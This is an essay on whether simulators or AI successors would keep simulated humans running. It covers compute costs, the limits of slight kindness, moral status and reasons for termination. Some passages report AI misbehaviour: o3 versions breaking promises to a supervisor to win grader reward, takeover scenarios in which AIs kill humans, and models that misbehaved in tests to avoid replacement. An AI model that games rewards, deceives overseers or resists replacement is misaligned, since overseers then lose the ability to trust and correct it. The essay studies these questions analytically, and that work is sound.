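People sometimes become good by a less intellectual route. Someone might start helping the neighbours to gain a good reputation and find, after some years, that they simply like helping. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a wiki article that Joshua Fox helped to write, traces this idea to Immanuel Kant. Fox doubts that such a shift would happen in a powerful AI because, as with the pill, changing your goals usually makes you less likely to achieve your current ones. This is one reason Fox and Shulman concluded in 2010 that superintelligence does not imply benevolence.

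Fox gave another argument in a talk that Cannon has summarised. An AI with a simple goal might use up things that humans value to achieve it, and a complicated goal would probably be no safer. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in the universe include living humans, so an AI with an arbitrary complex goal would almost certainly prefer an arrangement without them. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the goal is arbitrary, because nobody is going to choose an AI's goals at random.

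Cannon shares Fox's conclusion but is less convinced by some of the reasoning. He asks whether an AI that wanted to win at chess would be superintelligent if it destroyed the conditions that make chess possible. It probably wouldn't be, but it could preserve those conditions with just a board and one opponent. His better objection is that minds often have several competing goals, whose influence changes with the situation, so a superintelligence may not have one fixed purpose to defend, and humans certainly don't. Bostrom observes that we often let our values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are, and a person who is unsure what they want has some reason to keep thinking about it.

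Fox's argument therefore applies most strongly to a machine with a precise goal, and less strongly to descendants who inherited our muddled goals. But muddled values can also get worse, and Cannon himself warns against confusing general benevolence with the survival of humans.

Smart expects our artificial successors to be more ethical than we are, and researchers can now test whether AI models behave better as their training continues. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at greater capability and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the automated grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others learned the reverse.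 Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training made the model less honest in one case and more honest in the other. The model seems to have become better at doing what it had learned the grader rewards, which is neither moral progress nor moral decline. Greater capability did not bring good conduct by itself, though safety training might have changed the result.

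### Compromise without agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in trade than in moral agreement. They imagine a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can probably buy most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have the money. People with unusual moral views could make similar bargains. Suppose most of humanity wanted a comfortable and fairly traditional future, while a few utilitarians wanted to create as much happiness as possible. Both groups could get nearly everything they wanted if the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took the other galaxies.

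This could help simulated people too, because not everybody would have to care about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if most people cared little about digital beings, and treating them well took few resources, the minority who did care could secure it through trade. They think trade might work even if only one person in a million was both right about morality and willing to act on it.

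Others have proposed dividing space in a similar way. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who would welcome a radically different "worthy successor", and raises the possibility of a compromise between them. An essay in Forethought's newsletter about handing the future over to AIs that pursue the good suggests that present human values could govern the region around us while distant places produced as much value as possible. Such a deal might be generous to anyone living near the Earth when it was signed, but people inside a simulation would benefit only if one of the parties asked to include them.

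These arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, though not by much. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put that value, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5% to 10%. These figures don't measure the chance that our descendants would spare us, since they could waste 90% of the future's potential and still treat their simulations very kindly.

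However, trade requires people who have to bargain. If a singleton or a small group controlled everything, the people who cared about simulated minds might have nothing to bargain with, or might not exist. Under majority rule, the majority could ban something a minority valued highly, such as keeping old simulations running.

Bargaining creates a danger of extortion. In the essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand Bob's resources by threatening to mistreat a great many animals. Threats against simulated people could work equally well. A simulator who learned that others would pay to keep us alive might threaten to delete us, or do something worse, unless they paid more. MacAskill and Moorhouse haven't studied threats closely, but they think that carrying out even a small number of them could destroy much of the value of a future built on compromise.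 Superintelligent advisers might make contracts that nobody could break, but Alice could use one to make her threat believable.

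## Would sparing us be so cheap that a little kindness is enough?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a small minority could pay to protect digital beings if protecting them took few resources. Many optimists believe it would take almost none. If they are right, our descendants would only need to care about us very slightly, just as someone with no great love of snails will still step around one on the path. They could be morally ordinary and disagree about ethics.

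### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power needed to run a human mind. The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated how much computation it takes to do the job of the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, which scientists already understood. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Bostrom's own estimate, based on the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) and how often they fire, is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He also uses Robert Bradbury's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second.

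The published version of the paper, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, then estimates how many operations it would take to simulate all of human history. Bostrom multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and gives the answer as roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶.

The answer should be about 15 times the printed figures. A hundred billion people living 50 years each have lived about 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds between them, so the total is 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. At the top of that range, one planet-sized computer would need about 15 millionths of its capacity for one second, not less than a millionth as Bostrom claims. This doesn't affect his argument, because he allows for errors of several orders of magnitude, and 15 microseconds is still trivial for a civilisation that can turn planets into computers.

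For people who are already in a simulation, the cost of continuing it matters more than the cost of its past. Suppose it contains ten billion people, and each brain needs 10¹⁶ operations a second. Together they need 10²⁶, which is 10⁻¹⁶ of what the planet-sized computer can do. Another billion years of life for all of them would use about three seconds' worth of its capacity. (The simulators would have to spread the work over a longer period, because each moment of a life depends on the one before.)

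The weakest number here is the one for the brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, but that is for matching the brain's abilities in a brain-like way. A conscious simulation might need much more detail. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the hardware requirements are "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. It cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ from a roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008. The cost of sparing us varies enormously across these estimates:

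| Operations per second for one brain | Share of one planet-sized computer needed for ten billion people | Time that computer needs for all human lives so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 10⁻¹⁸ | 15 nanoseconds |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | 10⁻¹⁷ | 150 nanoseconds |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper figure) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 15 microseconds |
| 10³⁰ (top of the 2008 range) | 1% | about 5 years |

The most pessimistic estimate, in the last row, is that keeping us running would take 1% of a planet-sized computer. Even a very rich civilisation might notice that, but if it had a million such computers, the share would fall to one part in a hundred million. So even on this estimate, keeping us running would take only a small share of its computing power, though a far larger one than on the other estimates.

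These figures cover only the brains. Bostrom thinks the rest of the world would add little, because simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in the view through a microscope only when somebody looked. Computers inside the simulation are an exception, since their users can check the results. Simulating our machines could eventually take more computing power than simulating us, especially if we started running simulations of our own. Bostrom says simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. Only simulators with unlimited resources, like Tipler's, could ignore how much computing power that would take.

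### From a tiny cost to a tiny kindness

The optimistic inference depends on two quantities: s, the share of an agent's resources needed to keep us running, and w, the weight it gives our survival as a fraction of the value of everything it could do with its resources. If giving up a share s of its resources means losing about the same share of everything else it wants, the agent should spare us whenever w is greater than s. With s at 10⁻¹⁶, it could care a thousand trillion times as much about all its other projects combined and still find us worth keeping.

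The agent may lose even less than that. If it does the most valuable things first, whatever it gives up for us will be among the least valuable things it planned to do.

The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, and 10⁻¹⁶ of that is about a cent. In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that human societies willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

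However, needing so few resources also makes us vulnerable to very small reasons for getting rid of us. It removes one motive for killing us, but it doesn't give a simulator any motive for sparing us. If keeping us running takes resources worth a cent, a simulator who finds our wars slightly distasteful, or who likes a tidy list of projects, has a stronger reason to delete us than saving the cent. Christiano accepts this, saying that when so few resources are at stake, even tiny preferences "one way or the other" will matter more than the resources.

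### What else could run on the same machine

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of the best alternative use you give up. A farmer who can earn £1,000 from an acre of wheat and £10 from an acre of poppies will plant wheat on the whole farm rather than give 1% of it to poppies. However large the farm is, and however small a part of it one acre is, she earns more by planting that acre with wheat.

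A simulator who wants as much happiness as possible is in the farmer's position. Suppose our world contains 10 units of happiness, and the same computing power could run redesigned people with 11. Replacing us would add only one unit to a total of perhaps a hundred thousand trillion, but a strict maximiser takes every improvement, however small. Even if it sincerely cares about us, in the sense that it would rather run our world than leave the machine idle, it would still delete us to make room for the happier people.

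The argument that a little kindness is enough because sparing us takes few resources is mistaken, because w should be the extra value of having us instead of the best thing that could replace us, not simply the value of having us. For a simulator who values only total happiness, w is negative as soon as it can design happier people, and a smaller s does not help. Goertzel's Joyous Growth has the same problem in another form.

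The farmer might still keep some poppies for two reasons. She might like them and want a few somewhere on her land, whatever they earn. An agent can similarly value particular people and refuse to accept anyone else as a substitute, as parents do with their children. Or she might have so much wheat that another acre of it is worth almost nothing. Similarly, a simulator whose other desires are nearly satisfied may have nothing better to do with our share of the machine. Human desires often weaken as they are satisfied, but a desire for as many happy people as possible does not. A rather selfish simulator with modest tastes might therefore be safer for us than a selfless one with unlimited ambitions.

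### A sliver of sunlight

The best-known dispute about small amounts of kindness is over whether an artificial superintelligence would spare any people still living on Earth when it arrives. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development say it will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024).

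Yudkowsky imagines that the AI builds a Dyson shell, a structure that surrounds the Sun and captures its light. To keep us alive on Earth, it would have to leave a hole for the sunlight that reaches us. The Earth blocks light like a disc of radius R at a distance d from the Sun, so it catches πR²/(4πd²) of the total. With a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and a distance of about 150 million kilometres, that share is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one part in two billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion. The same share of it is $77, which Arnault will not give you just because he is rich.

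Yudkowsky also doesn't think we could get our sunlight through trade. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both continue to exist. Trade protects the weaker party only if its work is worth more than the resources that keep it alive. After cars came in, a horse's work was sometimes worth less than its hay, and owners sent horses to the glue factory.

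Several readers objected that Arnault is a strange example, since he has given large sums to charity. One put the total at around $100 million, or a little under 0.1% of his fortune. That share is more than a million times what humanity would need. Another thought a better comparison would be asking Arnault to let people keep something they already have, which he would be much more likely to grant. Yudkowsky's side usually answers that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that being rich doesn't make him support any particular cause.

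Yudkowsky's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He argues that the size of the solar system won't save us if an AI doesn't care about us. An AI that did care would hardly need a large solar system to support us. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for eight billion people, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth alone. As he says about Arnault, the outcome depends almost entirely on the condition "if he wanted to."

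He is right, and his point applies to simulators too. The optimistic view is that our descendants would care and that caring would take few resources, so his essay doesn't refute it. But any doubt about whether they would care remains, however much computing power they have.

In the comments, one reader imagined humans begging a very advanced AI to leave them the Earth. The AI asks why it should, since humans are only one of its many predecessors, and if it gave them a planet, every earlier generation of AI would want one too. It adds that the first people to use fire and language might have a better claim than any of them, but they are long gone.

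The optimistic view faces a serious difficulty, because if sparing one world takes so little computing power, simulators can run a great many. If worlds like ours each use 10⁻¹⁶ of a planet-sized computer, ten thousand trillion of them will fill it. Each would need only a negligible share, but a civilisation that refused to end any of them could start a new one only by building more computers or slowing the old worlds down. We have reason to think that simulators run many worlds if they run any, since Bostrom's argument that we are probably simulated depends on the number being large.

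A kind civilisation could deal with this by running fewer simulations. For instance, it might set aside a tenth of its capacity for old worlds and start a new one only when there was room to keep it permanently. But that would be a real sacrifice, and a civilisation willing to make it would have more than a little kindness.

### Could slight caring suffice?

Christiano disagrees with Soares and Yudkowsky about whether powerful minds would probably care about us at all. In his essay, Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would use our atoms and would have no reason to "leave clever antagonists at your rear", since humans might build a rival AI. Christiano replied that complete indifference is a strong assumption. He guessed that an AI could gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humans. With so little at stake, he said, someone who expects everyone to die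 has to explain why the AI wouldn't have even a slight preference for keeping us alive.

Christiano's positive argument starts from humans, the only highly intelligent species we know. Humans spend well over a millionth of their resources on the wishes of creatures too weak to bargain with them. They kill cows to get something else they want, and seldom for a completely trivial gain. Human preferences are also a jumble, and if other minds have similarly messy preferences, there is a fair chance that these include a little kindness. Evolution or training would hardly tend to remove it, because spending a trillionth of one's resources on kindness is not much of a handicap. Christiano admits that one species is a very small sample, but he thinks it is better evidence than guesses about what minds in general are like.

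Soares answers that there are many ways of caring about weak creatures, and few of them would be good for us. He might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if he could use the same $5 to help them grow into beings who understand friendship. This is opportunity cost again, but here the competing option is also kind. A kind agent might not spend even a trillionth of its resources on what we want, because something close to it seems better.

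Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who love nature might still edit out the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could, and an AI that liked humans might want to edit us too. An AI that cared about people getting what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. An AI might also decide that nearly all living things count equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and think most AIs would never get even this close to caring about us in the right way, which they call "a narrow target".

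Christiano replies that ordinary kindness doesn't require a complete theory of what is good for the creatures you are trying to help. You can notice that they would rather not die, and if they hate your way of helping, you try something else. During the exchange, Soares moved a little towards the view that a random AI might keep the humans who already exist and warp them into something it liked better, which would count as survival only in a rather grim sense.

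That argument is about machines whose makers tried and failed to give them good values. Christiano's case is stronger for simulators who inherited human motives. Their kindness would also need less precision, because the simplest way to respect the wishes of people in a running simulation is to leave it running, which requires no theory of human welfare. But this would also leave all our existing suffering in place, and simulators who cared enough to spare us might feel obliged to change the simulation to reduce it.

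### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much AIs would give up by sparing us. If AIs seized power and expanded their industry as fast as possible, they would kill everyone as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans. Keeping humans alive would probably delay them by less than a month, and Greenblatt thinks they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. If they scanned everyone's brain and kept people only as digital minds, they might lose more like a trillionth.

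He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because somebody else would reward them. But he sees around a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough. One of his readers shared many of his intuitions but couldn't put the chance of even slight caring above 10% to 15%. Neither has much evidence, and the gap between their estimates reflects how little anyone knows about this.

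Greenblatt's overall forecast is much gloomier than the 70% figure alone. If AIs took over, he would expect about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction, partly because the AIs might kill people while still fighting for control. Simulated people are safer in this respect because they don't threaten their simulators. They are also already digital, so their simulators could spare them without scanning their brains or leaving them a planet.

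His reasons why a small motive might fail apply more easily to simulators. The agent might be so impatient that even a short delay to its plans seems like a serious loss. Several agents might be locked in a race, where any that used resources on kindness would fall behind. This matters less for simulators who have already finished expanding, but a researcher with a deadline could still be impatient.

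The agent might also never get round to sparing us. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that would take few resources but are unrelated to anything else they are doing. Almost everyone would prefer that a stranger's lost glove be returned, for example, but few people try to return it. Simulators might overlook us in the same way. That would do no harm if our simulation keeps running until somebody stops it, but if somebody has to renew it regularly, we might disappear because nobody got round to renewing it.

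### Paying the simulators to be kind

Agents who don't care about us might still spare us if somebody else rewarded them for it. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi describes how a future human civilisation could do this if it builds friendly AI and comes to control a large part of the universe. It would simulate many societies that are about to build their first superintelligence. If a simulated AI seizes power but promises never to harm the humans, and does so before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real, the simulators would give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans, they would stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

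A real AI that has just taken over a real planet can't tell whether it is in one of these tests. Let p be the probability that it is. By sparing the humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a test. So even an AI with no kindness, which only wants as many planets as possible, should spare them if 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

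Soares has three objections to schemes like this. First, humanity may have almost no chance of building friendly AI, in which case hardly anyone will exist to run the tests. In his example, success takes 75 lucky coincidences, each with an even chance, so its probability is about 1 in 4 × 10²². He says the survivors would then struggle to get a single star for everyone else, even if they traded away all their matter. Second, they wouldn't know what to offer, because one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Third, they might prefer to use their resources on themselves.

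Matolcsi doesn't think our chances are anywhere near that bad, and he sees no reason to calculate them from today, since humanity might have had many ways to reach a good outcome two hundred years ago. The survivors also wouldn't need to guess what an AI wanted, because they could give the planets to the simulated AI and let it decide. On the third objection, he promises to spend a lot of his own resources on the scheme if he lives to see such a future, and a few people like him might be enough.

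These answers are good but incomplete, because the scheme depends on p, which nobody knows. An AI would also have to consider every other reason someone might have to simulate it, including tests that reward the opposite behaviour. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of humans have at least as much reason as anyone else to simulate this moment on Earth, which is plausible but hard to check.

If our own simulators are unsure whether they are simulated, the same reasoning gives them some incentive to treat us well. But Matolcsi's simulators, who are friendly to humans and would give up planets to save them, plan to put simulated humans at the mercy of an AI to see what it does. People in those tests would exist because of someone's compassion and might still suffer badly.

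### Keeping the option open

Even a simulator with no kindness and no hope of a reward might keep us in case we turn out to be useful. It could always delete us later, whereas deletion is hard to reverse. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value". Since keeping us would take so few resources, a very small chance that we'd become useful could be enough.

Chakrabarti (2025) makes this argument in an open letter to future AIs, a revision of a 2023 letter by Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and a fourth author. An AI that plans to turn planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, and some of it might be a reason to want humans. It could meet aliens who judge it by how it treated its creators, or discover a universal morality that values biological life. If it had already wiped us out, it might be able to bring us back, but this would probably take a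 lot of resources, perhaps more than preserving us in the first place. The people it brought back would also be much less inclined to trust it.

The argument is reasonable for living humans and the ecosystem around them, because nobody knows how to store a rainforest. It is much less reassuring for simulated people, because their simulators could save them to a file instead of continuing to run them. The files would be easy to store. Even if a complete record of one brain took 10¹⁷ bits, ten billion of them would take 10²⁷. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics could hold about 10³¹ bits.

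A stored copy would serve nearly every purpose Chakrabarti lists. The simulators could study it, show it to aliens, or restart it if they discovered that we mattered. Restarting would be easy, and the people inside would have no reason to distrust anyone, since they wouldn't know they had ever stopped. If the simulation always gives the same results from the same starting conditions, the simulators could throw away the copy and keep only those conditions and a record of anything they changed during the run. On Bostrom's figures, they could recompute all of human history using a few microseconds of their computing capacity.

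Simulators would have a reason to run our world at some point rather than only store it, because only a running world can produce new ideas they might want. But they could run it whenever they liked and stop as soon as they had found out what they wanted to know.

Storage is better for us than termination, because we might wake up. Yudkowsky himself has mentioned the possibility that an AI would store us and sell us to aliens a billion years later. But a simulator that stored us only to keep its options open could do so forever without running us again. To keep us running, it would have to want our lives to continue now.

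## Would a more ethical civilisation refuse to switch off a simulation?

A simulator might want our lives to continue because it thinks ending them would be wrong. To think so, it would have to believe both that simulated people matter morally and that even a painless end would seriously wrong them. Kind and thoughtful beings might disagree about the second belief.

### Would simulated people count?

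David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that any conscious being matters morally, even one that cannot suffer. He considers zombies, which in philosophy are beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If a runaway trolley were about to kill a conscious person and you could divert it onto five zombies, it seems that you should. Chalmers also imagines beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, who see and think consciously but never enjoy or suffer anything. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one just to shorten your journey to work.

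Chalmers also thinks that a simulated brain would be conscious. Suppose surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job. You would behave as before and still say that coffee smelled good. If your experiences had been fading during the replacement, you would be badly wrong about your own mind despite thinking clearly, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. If experience can survive a change from neurons to chips, it can presumably survive a change to software with the same organisation.

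You and I each know that we're conscious, but simulators would have to infer it from our behaviour and our code. One who doubted that computers can be conscious, as David Pearce does, might see nothing wrong with deleting us. An ethical simulator who was unsure would have a reason to be careful, since deleting conscious beings would be a much worse mistake than sparing unconscious ones.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that suitably designed machines could be conscious and ask what we would owe them. They think such minds could matter in their own right, at least as much as humans do. They worry mainly that some digital minds might have much stronger moral claims than ours, which could endanger simulated humans as much as biological ones.

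### How people treat digital minds now

Surveys suggest that people have limited sympathy for digital minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Jacy Anthis and colleagues, reports that in 2023, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported banning sentient AI. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. More people supported welfare protections for AI systems with subjective experience than opposed them, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. That is not very reassuring, since people still treat animals such as chickens badly. Simulated humans might get more sympathy than chatbots, though, particularly from their own descendants.

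How AI companies treat old models is another small piece of evidence. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and Anthropic could use them to run the model again. Anthropic also interviews models about their retirement and records their preferences, but doesn't promise to act on them.

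Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for developers that lists the company's newest models, still includes the commitment to long-term preservation. According to The Decoder, the company has made the same pledge in Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have.

Anthropic gives several reasons besides the models' own welfare, which it calls the most speculative reason. Users get attached to particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. In tests, some models also misbehaved to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. Here, creators are sparing their creations partly out of moral caution and partly because it is useful and takes few resources.

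But keeping the weights only stores a model, and Anthropic says the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and the company gave it a newsletter for its essays after it asked for a way to share its reflections. Many users and researchers had found Opus 3 especially compelling, and Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. If simulators behaved like this, they would store most of their old simulations and keep a few favourites running.

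*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight's 2026 essay for the research lab Anima Labs, argues that even this is too little, because many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to retirement. Newer models mind it less, and the essay suggests that they may have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Nobody knows whether any of these models has experiences, and what they say about retirement depends on how they were trained. This makes it hard to respect their wishes, since a creator who can shape its creatures' attitudes could make them willing to be switched off.

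### Pausing, storing, moving and ending

A simulator who wanted its computer back could pause us, store us or move us somewhere else instead of deleting us. How good these options are depends on the moral theory. Under welfare-based theories such as utilitarianism, what matters is how well people's lives go. Under rights-based theories, some ways of treating a person are wrong even if they lead to a good result. Under consent-based theories, what matters is whether the people affected have agreed, or would agree if asked.

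A pause is the easiest kind of switch-off to defend. A doctor who put you to sleep for a year without asking would wrong you, because you would miss a year of your friends' lives. But if a simulator paused our whole world, everyone would stop and restart together, so nobody would miss anything. A utilitarian would not object as long as the simulators still had time to run the rest of our lives. We haven't consented to a pause, but it is hard to see why anyone would refuse.

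People whose simulation is paused and stored may never be restarted. For a utilitarian, a person who is never restarted is no better off than a dead one. Someone who believes in rights might say that the simulator hasn't killed anybody but owes the stored people a restart when possible. Storage also makes consent harder to judge, because many people would accept it for the chance of waking up, while others might prefer a definite end to leaving a copy of their mind with whoever inherits the computer.

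It is unclear whether people would survive being moved. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or the same person running again. If the copies are new people, the simulator has killed us and made lookalikes. Otherwise, the move is more like emigration. A utilitarian would approve if life were better at the destination, but forcing people to emigrate usually violates their rights, even when the new country is nicer. A considerate simulator could ask us first. Asking would spoil any experiment that depended on our not knowing we were simulated, but the experiment would be over by then.

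Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because once it arrives we no longer exist. On this view, switching off a simulation and instantly deleting eight billion people would harm none of them. The usual reply is that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had, which is why it seems worse to die at 20 than at 90. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if a digital mind could live for a very long time but is deleted almost at once, its early death might be a large deprivation, or very unfair if others live out long lives. So a utilitarian who expected our future to be good would count our termination as an enormous loss, unless something better took our place.

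A right not to be killed might protect us less than we'd hope. Our world lasts only while a computer works on it, so a simulator could say that it was merely withdrawing its support. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined in 1971 that you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. She thought you would be entitled to disconnect yourself. But somebody had kidnapped you and connected you to the violinist, whereas our simulators would have chosen to create people who depended on them. They are more like parents, who can't excuse starving a child by saying that they only stopped providing food. (Parents can give a child up for adoption. A simulator could similarly hand our world to somebody willing to run it.)

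Consent could justify switching off a simulation only if everyone in it agreed, since I can't agree to your death. Some people would probably agree, but the simulator could let them die and keep the rest of us running.

### Three moral arguments for switching us off

A compassionate simulator might decide that our world contains more suffering than happiness. Most people say in surveys that they are fairly happy, but the total would have to include chickens, farmed fish and perhaps insects, and could easily be negative. Ending the world would then seem merciful, like putting down a dog in pain.

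A vet puts down a suffering dog because she can't cure it. A simulator controls everything in our world and could take away the pain or move the victims somewhere better. It might have avoided interfering to protect a study, but that reason no longer applies if it is ready to delete the simulation. People who find their lives worth living could also fairly object to dying because other people or animals were miserable. Mercy therefore justifies termination only if the simulator can't reduce the suffering in any other way, for example because doing so would change our minds so much that they would no longer be ours.

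The second argument is that happier minds could use our computer. Shulman and Bostrom think designed minds could be much happier than we are. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose all its future offspring, while no single meal brings a comparable gain, so natural selection favoured intense pain more than intense pleasure. A designer could make pleasures as strong as the worst agonies and leave out the boredom that makes ours fade. Electronic minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so experience thousands of years in one year. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources a "super-beneficiary". It resembles what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

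One reply is that an action can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody. Deleting us would take away everything we have, and nobody would be harmed if the happier minds were never created. This is a good reason not to replace us with people who don't exist yet. It is a weaker reason to spare us if the super-beneficiaries already exist and want our share of the computer to think faster. Shulman and Bostrom point out that extra speed benefits minds that are already running, so even someone who cares only about existing people has to take it into account.

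The replacing would also never stop. As soon as somebody designed a still happier mind, the happy minds would have to be replaced too. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economic version of this, in which owners keep erasing "obsolete" digital minds and loading the newest edition. A hundred minds that each live for one year have as much life in total as one mind that lives for a hundred years, but there are a hundred deaths instead of one. If death is bad in itself, and not only because it cuts a life short, constant replacement does a moral harm that total happiness doesn't measure. A strict utilitarian would ignore this harm and keep replacing minds, but most other people would think something had gone badly wrong. I don't see how a civilisation that treated its members as containers for happiness could be safe to live in.

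The third argument is about moral status. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, holds that the same interest can count for more in a being with higher moral status, and that this status depends on psychological capacities. If so, there could be beings as far above us as we are above mice. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman status a "super-patient". Others think humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed.

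Even if super-patients are possible, having a higher status than someone doesn't entitle you to kill them for a small benefit. Many people think they matter more than dogs, but few would kill a dog to use its kennel as a shed. If each simulator counted a thousand times as much as each of us, killing eight billion of us would still be as bad as killing eight million simulators.

The claim is more dangerous when something important to the superior beings is scarce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people can lose out to minds with stronger claims even if nobody violates any rights, because those minds may be entitled to more public help. Simulated people need computing power to stay alive, and a government that would never kill anyone might still redirect ours, as a hospital might give its last ventilator to the patient who will benefit most. A prudent civilisation could avoid the conflict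 by not creating minds whose claims would crowd out everyone else's, and Shulman and Bostrom recommend planning which kinds of digital minds to create.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with morality

In *Historical Simulations*, Jenkins (2006) expects simulators to end their simulations at about the point in history when the technology for making them first became widely available, to avoid simulations within simulations. He estimates that this will be around 2050 and concludes that "Long range planning beyond this date would therefore be futile."

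Calling long-term planning futile is too strong. Someone who is 90% sure that the world will end in 2050 should still save for a pension, because there is a 10% chance they will need it. Jenkins's date also depends on a 2006 forecast of how fast computers would improve, and on the assumption that simulators would stop at exactly that point, though they could stop earlier or allow some simulations within the simulation.

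Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, list ten possible causes of termination, from the one they find most probable to the least:

1. The simulation needs more computing power than the simulators have.
2. Its purpose was to study how advanced AI arises, and that has now happened.
3. Its purpose was to study global catastrophes, so it probably ends in one.
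4. Glitches or viruses build up until somebody has to reload it.
5. The people inside find undeniable evidence that they are simulated.
6. It has solved the problem it was for.
7. There is an accident, such as a power cut.
8. Somebody ends a simulation further up the chain.
9. Everyone inside has died, or all natural processes have stopped.
10. The simulated civilisation crosses some threshold we don't know about.

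Only the last leaves much room for a moral motive, since the unknown threshold might be a certain amount of suffering. Turchin and colleagues conclude that the most likely kinds of simulation, with one exception, would end within a few hundred years or sooner. They suggest that simulations studying how civilisations fare around the arrival of advanced AI would run for about 150 years from the start of the twentieth century, and so would also end around 2050. Both this date and Jenkins's are largely guesses about when a few technologies will arrive, so the match doesn't confirm his.

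The ranking is a matter of judgement, and some of the reasoning behind it is doubtful. Turchin and colleagues give the Bitcoin network as an example of a heavy load, putting it at about 10²³ operations a second in 2019. But on Bostrom's estimate, simulating ten billion brains would take at least a thousand times as much computation, so Bitcoin would add little to the load on a computer that could simulate us. Nested simulations are a more serious threat because they can multiply without limit. If a world runs a thousand simulations and each of those runs a thousand more, the computer at the top has to support a million worlds at the second level alone.

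### Greene's argument

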